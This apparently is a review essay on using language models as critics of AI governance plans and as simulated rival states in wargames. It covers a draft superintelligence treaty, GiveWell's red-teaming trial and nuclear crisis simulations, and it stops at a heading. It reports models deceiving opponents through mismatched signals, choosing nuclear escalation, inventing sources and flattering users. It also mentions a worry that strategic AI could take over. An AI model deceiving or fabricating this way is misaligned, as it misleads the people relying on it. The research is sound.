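# Language models as critics and simulated adversaries of AI governance and strategy proposals

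## What it means to test a governance plan with a language model

A governance proposal for advanced AI sets out who may build the most capable systems, within what limits, and who checks compliance. Some proposals are written as law, such as a draft treaty or a licensing statute, while others are strategies for what a government or company should do, and in what order, as the technology advances. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list the main types: licensing AI developers, strengthening defences early, pooling frontier research in one international project, racing ahead while slowing rivals, and preventing the creation of superintelligence until the world is ready for it. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

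A government can pilot a tax rule in one region and compare the results with another, but nobody can compare a treaty between the United States and China with a different one signed under the same conditions. Some failures would also leave no chance to revise the text. Scher and colleagues design their plan on the premise that even one successful breakout, by anyone anywhere, would be too many. So people who draft such plans first attack them on paper, or have others do it, to find their weaknesses. This is usually called red-teaming, and since about the mid-2020s, language models have done some of it.

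### A draft agreement to attack

The plan by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, is specific enough to show what an attacker can use.

The agreement would bind the United States and China first and other states later. Each party would refrain from building superintelligence and would stop anyone in its territory from building it. The full draft limits the computation used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before training it. It counts this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), a chip's basic arithmetic steps. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. For any permitted run above 10²², a developer would have to open its code and data to a new international body and wait for written approval from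 American and Chinese inspectors on site. Within 120 days, every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Research that pushes general AI towards superintelligence, or that undermines verification, would be controlled or banned. To catch cheating, the parties would rely on their intelligence services, whistleblowers and short-notice "challenge inspections". According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. A party could leave after 12 months' notice.

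The numbers depend on one another. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² in roughly a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. That is why the draft can leave small clusters unmonitored. But Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, and the safe size for an unmonitored cluster would shrink accordingly. The draft therefore also restricts research, a measure that Scher and colleagues themselves call controversial. They also concede that chips would continue to exist, so a state that broke the agreement might move faster than others could respond, and that the design assumes progress will keep requiring enormous computation.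 They describe their thresholds as best guesses.

### How people test such plans

The simplest test is to show the draft to people who know the field. Scher and colleagues thank ten readers by name, and part of their paper answers objections about why the pause should not come later, why research should be restricted, and whether the plan would enable authoritarian rule. They also acknowledge using language models for background research, drafting and refinement, but they do not list criticism. A closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It states that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, gaps that outside readers are supposed to fill.

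Review continues after publication. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Tom Davidson objected that the plan builds up "dry tinder": it lets the world build a great deal of computing power while restricting its use for research, so if the rules collapsed, developers could quickly redirect all of it to research. The group responded by proposing, in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a variant that limits the computing power itself.

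Many plans are not concrete enough for an objection like Davidson's. The AI Futures Project addresses this with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone making a proposal tries to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. The plan is flawed if a treaty signatory would gain by cheating but complies in the story for no stated reason. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists other faults the exercise can expose, including empty slogans and goals such as "beat China" with no account of what happens after victory. The group reports that it wanted the two powers in its own scenario to agree to a pause, realised that much of the technology needed to verify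 a robust agreement did not yet exist, and added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story.

The method has drawbacks, which its proponents admit. A scenario follows one path through the future, and an author who has written it in detail may come to think it more likely than it is. Passing the test also proves little. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid, which is reasonable to require but isn't enough to justify awarding the contract. One reader objected that an equilibrium test misjudges leaders because they often act from ego or whim. The group does allow for actors who misread their interests, provided the author explains why they would. Still, the author decides what every actor wants, so an author who misjudges Beijing will do so throughout the scenario.

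A tabletop exercise hands those decisions to other people. It is a structured game, related to the military wargame, in which players act as decision-makers in a crisis or contest. The best-documented one on AI is Intelligence Rising, whose designers began work in 2017 and 2018. Players usually form four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to at most two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides up its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator, known in wargaming as the adjudicator, then decides the results of all the teams' moves at once. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

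Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* and found several patterns directly relevant to treaties. Cooperation was hard and usually came only when governments imposed it. Deception was common even under an agreement to slow down, and teams stole one another's models or algorithms in nearly every game. Losing blocs often turned to military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. These findings are valuable because they describe what informed people do in these roles, but they rely on the recollections of three facilitators who had also designed the game and decided the outcomes of its open-ended moves. The facilitators had filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk.

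Other institutions run shorter exercises. RAND, the American policy research institute, puts participants into an acute crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor as chair (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). These exercises produce judgements about readiness. In a scenario about a robot insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis hit, faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, and tougher infrastructure. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports several hundred simulations.

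All of this takes expert time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that full-scale wargames can take a year or longer to plan, and the AI Futures Project finds that nobody has publicly worked through any rival to Plan A in comparable depth. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, tried to map ways of intervening against about five major risks. In *AI safety needs better field-level coordination*, it counted some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. It found language models "okay at doing a first pass" with enough nudging, but had trouble getting good interventions out of them. The appeal of the models is roughly that they are cheap to run and always available, while plans contain far more to check than the available people can cover.

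### Three uses of a model

A model acting as a critic receives the text of a plan and a request for objections. The request may include a persona prompt, which gives the model an identity such as a sceptical economist or a treaty lawyer. Suppose someone gives the model the chip rules in the draft agreement and asks how a company could get round them. The model might suggest, among other things, that the company set up dozens of subsidiaries with fifteen chips each. A person then has to check each suggestion. This one fails as it stands, because the draft forbids splitting up chips to stay under the limit. It may still help a careful reader, because the parties promise only "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of small lots, which raises a fair question about whether they would detect such splitting.

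A model acting as a simulated adversary gets a role and a situation. For example, it might play the leadership of a state that has signed the agreement, is running a secret project, and has just received an inquiry that it must answer within five days. The model responds with a move, such as admitting inspectors, stalling or giving notice of withdrawal, and usually gives reasons. The plan's author then answers with a countermove or revises the clause that failed. If the purpose is to find loopholes, the moves only have to be possible, and it hardly matters whether a real leader would choose them. Judging whether the treaty would hold requires likely moves, so the result depends on how closely the model resembles the people it represents. It is easy to drift from looking for loopholes to judging whether the treaty would hold without noticing.

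In a multi-agent simulation, several such agents interact over several turns in a shared world governed by rules. A designer supplies the roles, the starting conditions, the permitted actions and an adjudicator, which may be a person, a program or another model. The simulation produces a transcript and an end state. Its appeal is that the designer can run the same world hundreds of times, change one clause of a treaty, repeat the runs and compare how often the agreement collapses. However, the runs vary less than they seem to. If the model behind the agents misrepresents how governments respond to inspections, the same error will affect every run, and a larger sample will make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

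### Where a model's objections come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which developers set by training the model to predict the next token across a vast body of writing. When asked to criticise an arms-control treaty, the model draws on patterns from decades of argument about arms control. It will readily produce the objection that inspectors may miss a hidden site. That objection may not apply to this particular treaty, and the model can word a weak objection as fluently as a strong one.

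Prediction alone does not make a helpful assistant, so developers add post-training. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like those. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding, but no program can check whether a treaty would survive a change of government. For questions like that, training relies largely on human approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and it makes a model a less reliable critic. A model can also criticize too much because it tries to comply with the request. If asked for ten objections, it will generally supply ten, even if the plan has only two serious faults. A model asked to play a ruthless rival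 still has the habits of a polite assistant, and a persona prompt may not fully displace them.

### Three views

There are roughly three views on this. The first is that models are already useful critics, because a person reviews their objections before making a decision and can discard any that are wrong. The second is that models are useful stand-ins for adversaries, because they can play a hostile state at any time and as often as needed. The third is that neither use should inform decisions yet, because the output looks like expert judgement and nobody has shown that it deserves the weight people will give it.

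Much of the disagreement is about validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. When models serve as critics, the questions are whether they find objections that experts would value, whether they can tell those from weak ones, and whether a model told to disagree is doing more than playing a part. When models play adversaries or simulate societies, the questions are whether their choices resemble those of human leaders under pressure and whether the outcomes predict anything about real policies. Past policies are an imperfect check because a model's training data may already contain the outcome, a problem known as hindsight contamination. Even if each model does well on its own, ministries and institutes that all consult the same few systems may end up overlooking the same things.

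## The case for models as critics of draft plans

The case for model critics starts from the shortage of expert readers, and does not require a model to understand treaties better than a treaty lawyer does. A model can read the whole draft and a few hundred pages of background in minutes, and can do it again after every revision. It also has no career to protect, whereas a junior official may hesitate to tell a minister that the central clause does not work. A correct objection that nobody else has raised may save the plan, and dismissing a wrong one takes only a few minutes.

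*Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, a draft chapter from a guide for software engineers, argues that every organisation should have someone ready to comment on drafts quickly, but many have nobody. The author asked a model to find reasoning errors and unsupported claims in a strategy document. One of the model's criticisms was that the document included no plan for testing the strategy, which the author agreed was probably its most important gap. The author's main complaint was that there was too much feedback, so they picked three points and dropped most of the rest.

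### GiveWell's trial

The charity evaluator GiveWell has published much fuller evidence in *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). GiveWell researches global health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the most cost-effective ones. Its researchers spend more than 70,000 hours a year on this but cannot red-team everything they fund. From May to September 2025, they had language models red-team their work in six areas.

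GiveWell's researchers first gave a model a published report and asked for critiques. The answers tended to repeat concerns already in the report, raise academic points with no bearing on cost-effectiveness, or exaggerate. The researchers then settled on a three-step process. First, a model with a web-research mode wrote a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature. Second, another model received the summary, GiveWell's report and some internal documents, and generated 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering them. It then had to check whether the report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each could matter, and select the best 15. Third, GiveWell's staff read the list and decided what to pursue. The prompt also included questions meant to draw out less obvious problems, such as why someone from the community would say the programme won't work. GiveWell developed this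 process by trial and error and does not know which parts help.

About 85% of the critiques were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or rested on misunderstandings. The results by area were as follows.

| Area | Critiques generated | Worth investigating | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
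| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three runs, total not given | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

One of the new objections concerned GiveWell's estimate of the effect of malnutrition treatment, which relied partly on comparing children's weight before and after. Programmes admit children when they are at their worst, so some would have gained weight anyway, and GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. The eleven objections that staff already knew about are also some evidence of the model's ability as a critic, because they were missing from the documents it received. A reader suggested that the model might have learned them from GiveWell's website during training, but GiveWell replied that they were not in its public writings on those topics either.

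The models also made things up. To support a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from investing in piped water, one model cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that do not seem to have existed. The models also gave effect sizes, such as a 15–25% loss of cost-effectiveness, with no solid basis, possibly because they could not work with GiveWell's large spreadsheets. The prompt told the model to filter its own list, but GiveWell found that the model was no help with this.

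### What a useful objection costs

The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area, with 15 minutes for setup and roughly an hour to review 15 critiques, or about four minutes each. If 15% of the critiques are useful, each list yields 2.25 useful objections, or one per 33 minutes of staff time. In December 2025 GiveWell guessed, without systematic retesting, that newer models had raised the share to around 30%, which would halve the time per useful objection to 17 minutes. At an assumed $100 per hour of staff time, each useful objection would cost about $56 at the 15% rate and $28 at the 30% rate.

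Objections that GiveWell had not already thought of took longer to find. Work on the five areas with a single run took about 375 minutes and produced six such objections, or about one an hour. These figures exclude the months spent developing the prompt and the research needed to check whether an objection is right. "Useful" here means only that a researcher thought the objection worth looking into.

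People are slower than models, but they have found more important problems. In 2023, a team of GiveWell researchers and outside experts spent two weeks on each of four top charities and identified four mistakes and ten other key issues, according to GiveWell's *November 2024 Updates* (2024). Even if only one person had done the work, in 40-hour weeks, that would be 23 hours per issue. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that the exercise led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and not to make about $20 million in grants that it otherwise would have, out of roughly $340 million. Most of that effect came from a single issue, relying on one source for disease data. GiveWell does not expect the models' critiques to change its grantmaking much.

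So the cost per objection makes the models look more useful than they are. The same history still supports using them, because it shows that some objections are worth far more than others. When one good objection can redirect tens of millions of dollars, it is worth reading many bad ones at four minutes each, provided the models sometimes find one that valuable, which GiveWell's trial did not show.

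### Whether the sifting pays

A reader of GiveWell's forum post objected that staff could have used the time they spent sifting the models' output to read the literature themselves, and might have learned more. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell replied that nobody there had rigorously compared the two. He thought the models were worth the time on subjects GiveWell had studied little, such as syphilis treatment and family planning, but not on bed nets or vaccinations, which it had studied a lot. Another commenter described language models as powerful search engines, almost incapable of thinking for themselves. Phillips largely agreed, but said that searching the literature and comparing it with GiveWell's reports had been enough to produce a handful of good leads per programme. If he is right, the method works when others have written a great deal that the plan's author hasn't read. GiveWell already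 knew the literature on bed nets, and Phillips added that malaria vaccines are too new to have much.

The table fits this pattern only loosely. There were two new objections for syphilis and none for seasonal malaria medicine, but there were as many for bed nets as for water chlorination. With numbers this small, one more or one fewer objection would change how well the table fits. Phillips's answer is a modest judgement, informed by running the trial.

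He also predicted that a first pass by a model would be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. GiveWell has since built a system of several agents, most with red-teaming personas and a few for quality control. Phillips says this system performs better, though he gives no figures. In an episode recorded in August 2026, GiveWell reported that a model it had trained could, with human oversight, catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations and save staff tedious checking, but that it had had "more limited success" using AI to critique its research. Wrong formulas are probably easier to catch than doubtful assumptions because identifying them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the programme.

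Some of the waste may come from asking one model to do everything at once. Todd argued this in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* and rebuilt the process for water chlorination, using only public material. Separate agents proposed objections on narrow topics, each with a note of what GiveWell had already adjusted for. Another agent checked every factual claim and citation, another ran calculations on GiveWell's spreadsheet, and two more debated the remaining objections. Of 31 objections, 28 passed, and the model fees were about $30. That 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because GiveWell's staff judged the objections in the first trial, while Todd screened his with his own filters, which he concedes may be too lenient. He also used a different company's model, so any improvement may not be due to the new design. Separating the steps still makes sense,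 because an agent that only has to check whether a source exists has a much easier job than one that must also come up with good objections.

### The procedure applied to the draft agreement

The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues could go through the same steps. Whoever runs the exercise should first decide what to ask. In rough notes on red-teaming, Alex, a member of GiveWell's staff, suggests asking for the top ways "we could be wrong" and what research to do next, and producing a ranked list. Alex favours problems that could change the whole approach over small corrections, and also recommends looking for ways the plan is better than its authors think, since red-teaming tends to skew negative.

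A research model would then summarise the literature on inspections, declarations and withdrawal in earlier arms-control treaties. According to Phillips, the method should work best here, because that literature is large and people who draft AI treaties often come from other fields. It should do worse on methods for monitoring AI chips, which have a much smaller literature.

The critic model would next produce its 20 to 30 candidates. The three that follow are illustrations, not the output of a real run.

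The first objection is that better algorithms will gradually make the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP too high. This is true, but Scher and colleagues already say so and restrict research for that reason. The objection therefore fails the novelty check, and a model that follows its instructions should drop it.

The second objection is that a developer could train in instalments, because only runs above 10²² FLOP need approval. A declared facility with 10,000 H100s performs about 10¹⁹ operations a second at full speed, so it would finish a run just below that line in about 17 minutes. A dozen such runs, each continuing from the last, would together pass the 10²³ limit on post-training in under four hours without any of them needing approval. A reviewer can check whether this works by looking up how the draft defines a run. The objection fails if the definition adds up all the computation spent on one model,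 but if it counts each session separately, the draft needs another sentence to prevent this.

The third concerns the approval, which must come in writing from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either government could hold up the other's lawful projects, or those of a company in a third country, by not signing. The reviewer would check whether the draft sets a deadline for a decision and limits the grounds for refusal. If the model adds that this flaw would cut the number of countries joining by 15–25%, the reviewer should delete the number and keep the objection, since the number has no source and the objection holds without it.

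At GiveWell's rates, an hour of review would cut a list of 15 objections to two to five. Reviewing objections to the draft treaty would probably take longer, because GiveWell's reviewers were judging criticism of their own research, whereas these objections would range over chip engineering, international law and Chinese politics. Few people could dismiss bad objections in all three fields at four minutes each.

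### Judging an argument without settling the question

Nobody knows whether the agreement would make the world safer, but a qualified reviewer may still be able to tell a good objection to it from a bad one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is about conceptual questions, which have no answer anyone can look up and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. It argues that in philosophy, arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. Judging an argument becomes easier still when the evaluator can see which arguments others have already made, and sometimes when the evaluator asks about one quality at a time, such as how central the argument is. The paper adds that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions.

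Their example is utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. Suppose Alice defends it and Bob raises two objections. The first is that people's intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one, seem to depend on more than consequences. The second is that the theory has problems if the amount of welfare is infinite. Philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is true, but Bob's objections can still be assessed. Both are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The first is more central, while the second is easier to make watertight but becomes almost irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

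Likewise, someone who wants to prevent superintelligence and someone who wants to build it quickly can agree that the objection about instalments in the draft agreement is serious if the draft counts each session separately and worthless otherwise.

Cooper and colleagues tested the idea while rating critiques for their collection. Four to six people independently scored the same critiques, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told not to change their scores merely because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how compelling an appeal to intuition was. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments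 substantially reduces subjectivity but cannot remove it, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

This is good support for the thesis, with two qualifications for anyone planning to apply it to a treaty. First, reaching agreement took effort. Carefully rating one short critique took 5 to 15 minutes, even before any discussion, so four minutes per objection may be too few. Second, many objections to a treaty depend on facts, such as whether inspectors would notice a hidden data centre, which two reasonable people can't settle by examining the argument.

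### From critics to "AI intellectuals"

Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for forecasting and decision analysis, wants AI to do much more than criticise plans. Gooen argues for "AI intellectuals", systems that analyse strategic questions and earn as much trust as the most credible human experts by performing well over time. Gooen observes that the writers and forecasters whom people in AI safety trust most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, so their work doesn't obviously require a human. Such a system could also show its reasoning and repeat an analysis with different assumptions, which would let a reader see what the conclusion depends on. Some object that nobody can check strategic advice. Gooen says the same is true of much human advice, and proposes testing the systems by having forecasters predict today how a much more trusted AI will rate a given strategy in ten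 years. The systems need not surpass people to be useful, just as driver-assistance features were useful before cars could fully drive themselves.

One critic worried that strategic skill might be the last capability an AI needs to take over the world, and recommended building more passive systems. Gooen expects the skill to develop gradually and thinks systems that give advice need little power to act.

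Much of this is a prediction about what people could build. Gooen's own critique tool still needed a lot of work in late 2025. It runs separate checks on a document for factual errors, fallacies, faulty arithmetic and so on. QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost*, which introduced the tool, describes its rate of false alarms as significant and recommends using it to flag issues that a person then reviews. One user found that it had marked a sentence in an introduction as unsupported, although most of the article went on to support it. Another reported similar misreadings of philosophical drafts but found them somewhat useful because they showed how readers might misunderstand the text. Finding possible misreadings is more useful for a treaty than for an essay, since some of a treaty's readers will be lawyers looking for a misreading that suits their side.

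## The case for models as stand-ins for rival states and firms

A government is unlikely to lend its officials to a rival that wants to test a treaty against them, so Western analysts usually play Beijing or Moscow in Western wargames, and they rely on their own side's picture of the adversary. Wargames are also expensive. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an early argument for using language models in wargames from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a typical US government wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Good players are hard to book, and Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to find. CSIS proposes that language models play these roles.

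Models can also play the same game many times. A human game usually happens only once or a few times, so nobody can tell whether a plan failed because it was bad or because one player had a bad day. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a defence research centre, is setting up a wargaming lab in which AI agents play adversary leaders. Its staff hope to run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days" (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that software can record far more of the players' reasoning than traditional methods do. They want critics to compare models with actual human players. No experiment can fully control those players' backgrounds and moods, and they tend to act more readily in a game than leaders do in reality.

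### How a simulation works

The designer starts by writing a persona prompt for each actor, covering its aims, its resources, its leader's temperament and what it believes about its opponent. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games run by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves the US intelligence agencies. Some characters were based on public information about historical foreign leaders, from sources such as Wikipedia. The underlying model's own tendencies still affected how the characters behaved. A small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards negotiation even when its character would not have, while a larger one did so less.

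A fixed menu of permitted moves makes runs easy to count and compare, but it can't produce a move that the designer did not think of. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the Snow Globe software, argues that language models make it possible to automate games in which players describe their moves in their own words. The adjudicator then has the difficult task of deciding what follows from a move that nobody planned for.

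The designer also decides whether the players move in turn or at the same time. Simultaneous moves force each side to predict the other's. The designer chooses how much the model can remember, since it has access only to the earlier turns that the software includes in its input. The game usually also has a score or some other rule for who wins, and this rule can determine the result before play begins.

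Suppose a model plays a company deciding whether to hide a cluster of AI chips from the inspectors in the draft agreement on superintelligence. The designer awards the company 10 points if the cluster stays hidden and deducts 40 if inspectors find it. If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding the cluster earns an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, points. A competent player that knows *p* will therefore cheat when *p* is below 20% and comply when it is above 20%. Nobody knows the real figure, so a finding that companies comply would only reflect the designer's guess. The designer might still learn how the company would hide the chips, as long as the model can propose its own methods.

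### Payne's nuclear crisis game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an unusually detailed simulation, though it concerns nuclear war rather than AI. Kenneth Payne, a political scientist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resembled the Cold War powers. One had better technology, far more warheads and a cautious young president, while the other had a much larger army and an unpredictable premier.

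Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit: a test of an alliance leader's resolve and two contests between a rising power and a declining one. The other four ended after 12 to 20 turns. They were a race for rare minerals, a standoff over territory, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared the other would strike first.

Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move and stated its confidence. In the decision phase, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal, and explained how the action fitted the forecast. Both sides moved simultaneously and learned of each other's choices only afterwards. The software showed each model its opponent's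 signals and actions from the previous five turns. Major deceptions stayed visible for longer but faded by about 15% a turn.

The models chose actions from a 30-option escalation ladder, which Payne adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. They saw a description of each option but not its numerical value. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Payne also gave any action valued at 125 or above a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming an action one to three rungs higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

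| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Games with a move at 450 or above | Games reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 14%, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

The win–loss records leave out the games that models played against themselves.

Claude Sonnet 4 won its open-ended games partly through deception. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but its nuclear-level actions usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents were slow to adjust. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost, but it was far more aggressive when it had a deadline. In one regime-survival game against Gemini, it showed restraint for 18 turns. On the eighteenth, it signalled a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional assault. Gemini predicted conventional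 war for the next turn. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and nearly out of time, and it chose multiple battlefield nuclear strikes. An accident escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war.

Payne suspects that training on human preferences gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for aggression, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the scenarios with deadlines also described more alarming situations. In the first-strike scenario, players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

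### How far the models escalated

Payne reports that models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and that 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The first figure is best read as an upper bound, because it counts every move at 450 or above, including two rungs that are only threats. Even the most aggressive model chose such moves at most 11% of the time, according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum.

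The critique is mainly about the accidents, which could only make a move more aggressive. There were 46 of them, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne acknowledges this, but he also cites those two wars as evidence that GPT-5.2 was "willing" to go that far. The critique is right that they don't show this, because GPT-5.2 had chosen lower levels of escalation both times. Only Gemini ever chose all-out war.

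Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move they made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 25% of cases. The rate was lower for moves at 450 or above, though Payne gives it as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

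The rules encouraged the striking absence of concessions. The side that escalated further gained territory, and the side with more territory won, regardless of how many people had died. A player following the score would soon learn that conceding led to defeat. The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of the alliance scenario without going beyond nuclear signalling. But they make it hard to tell how much of the aggression came from the models.

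League and Dawson found a different pattern in their game, in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they do not know whether this or the lack of assigned goals explains the difference from Payne's results.

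Payne considers simulation a powerful tool "only if properly calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning", and he doesn't present his models as ready substitutes for leaders. He sees some resemblance already, such as between GPT-5.2's optimism about its opponents and the wishful thinking of human leaders. He sees a large gap on nuclear weapons, because the models treated battlefield use as another step in escalation, while no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He had no human players to compare the models with, although other researchers have compared how experts and models handle the same crisis. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

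More runs would improve the statistics but not the calibration. For calibration, League and Dawson suggest checking models against mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players. They concede that none of these checks would settle how leaders behave near nuclear war, because there is almost no record of it.

### A simulated Russia against NATO officers

In Payne's games, models played only each other, but *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game in which people faced a model. George Mason University's National Security Institute held the game in November 2025 with 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. In each round, the NATO players had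 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority.

The institute's prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime. The weights could shift slightly during play. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. A separate penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to combine the weights and the penalty into a single national decision, with a rationale of two or three sentences and a one-line summary of each institution's view. A gamemaster checked the answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

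The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the model's combination of military, economic, legal and media pressure coherent and recognisably Russian. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. Some NATO players wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument. The model's response exposed a disagreement within the alliance that would matter even if the real Russia had acted differently, which is probably the exercise's best evidence for using a simulated adversary.

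The model was less convincing as a portrait of Russia. Reviewers found it too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, never approached another leader privately and never reacted out of proportion. It raised the pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did, and its simulated Russian state had none of the corruption, delays or bad information that hamper the real one. Some moves seemed to have no purpose, such as a proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment. In its short rationales, the model described what a move would achieve but not why it chose that move over the alternatives. Wolfe blames much of this on the prompt, which described Russia's institutions but not Putin's personality or appetite for risk, and left out military intelligence.

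The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform on the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Wolfe still credits the model with inventing a legal justification plausible enough to make the allies argue about how to answer it. A real government might make a false legal claim on purpose, but with a model, nobody could tell whether the claim was a bluff or a mistake. Anyone testing a treaty would need to know which it was before redrafting a clause in response.

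The exercise was a single game, and no human team played Russia for comparison. Its simulated Russia was cautious, while Payne's leaders were reckless, but each game had a built-in incentive to behave that way. George Mason penalised escalation, and Payne rewarded it with territory. Both games therefore provide little evidence of how far a real government would escalate.

### Finding a move and predicting one

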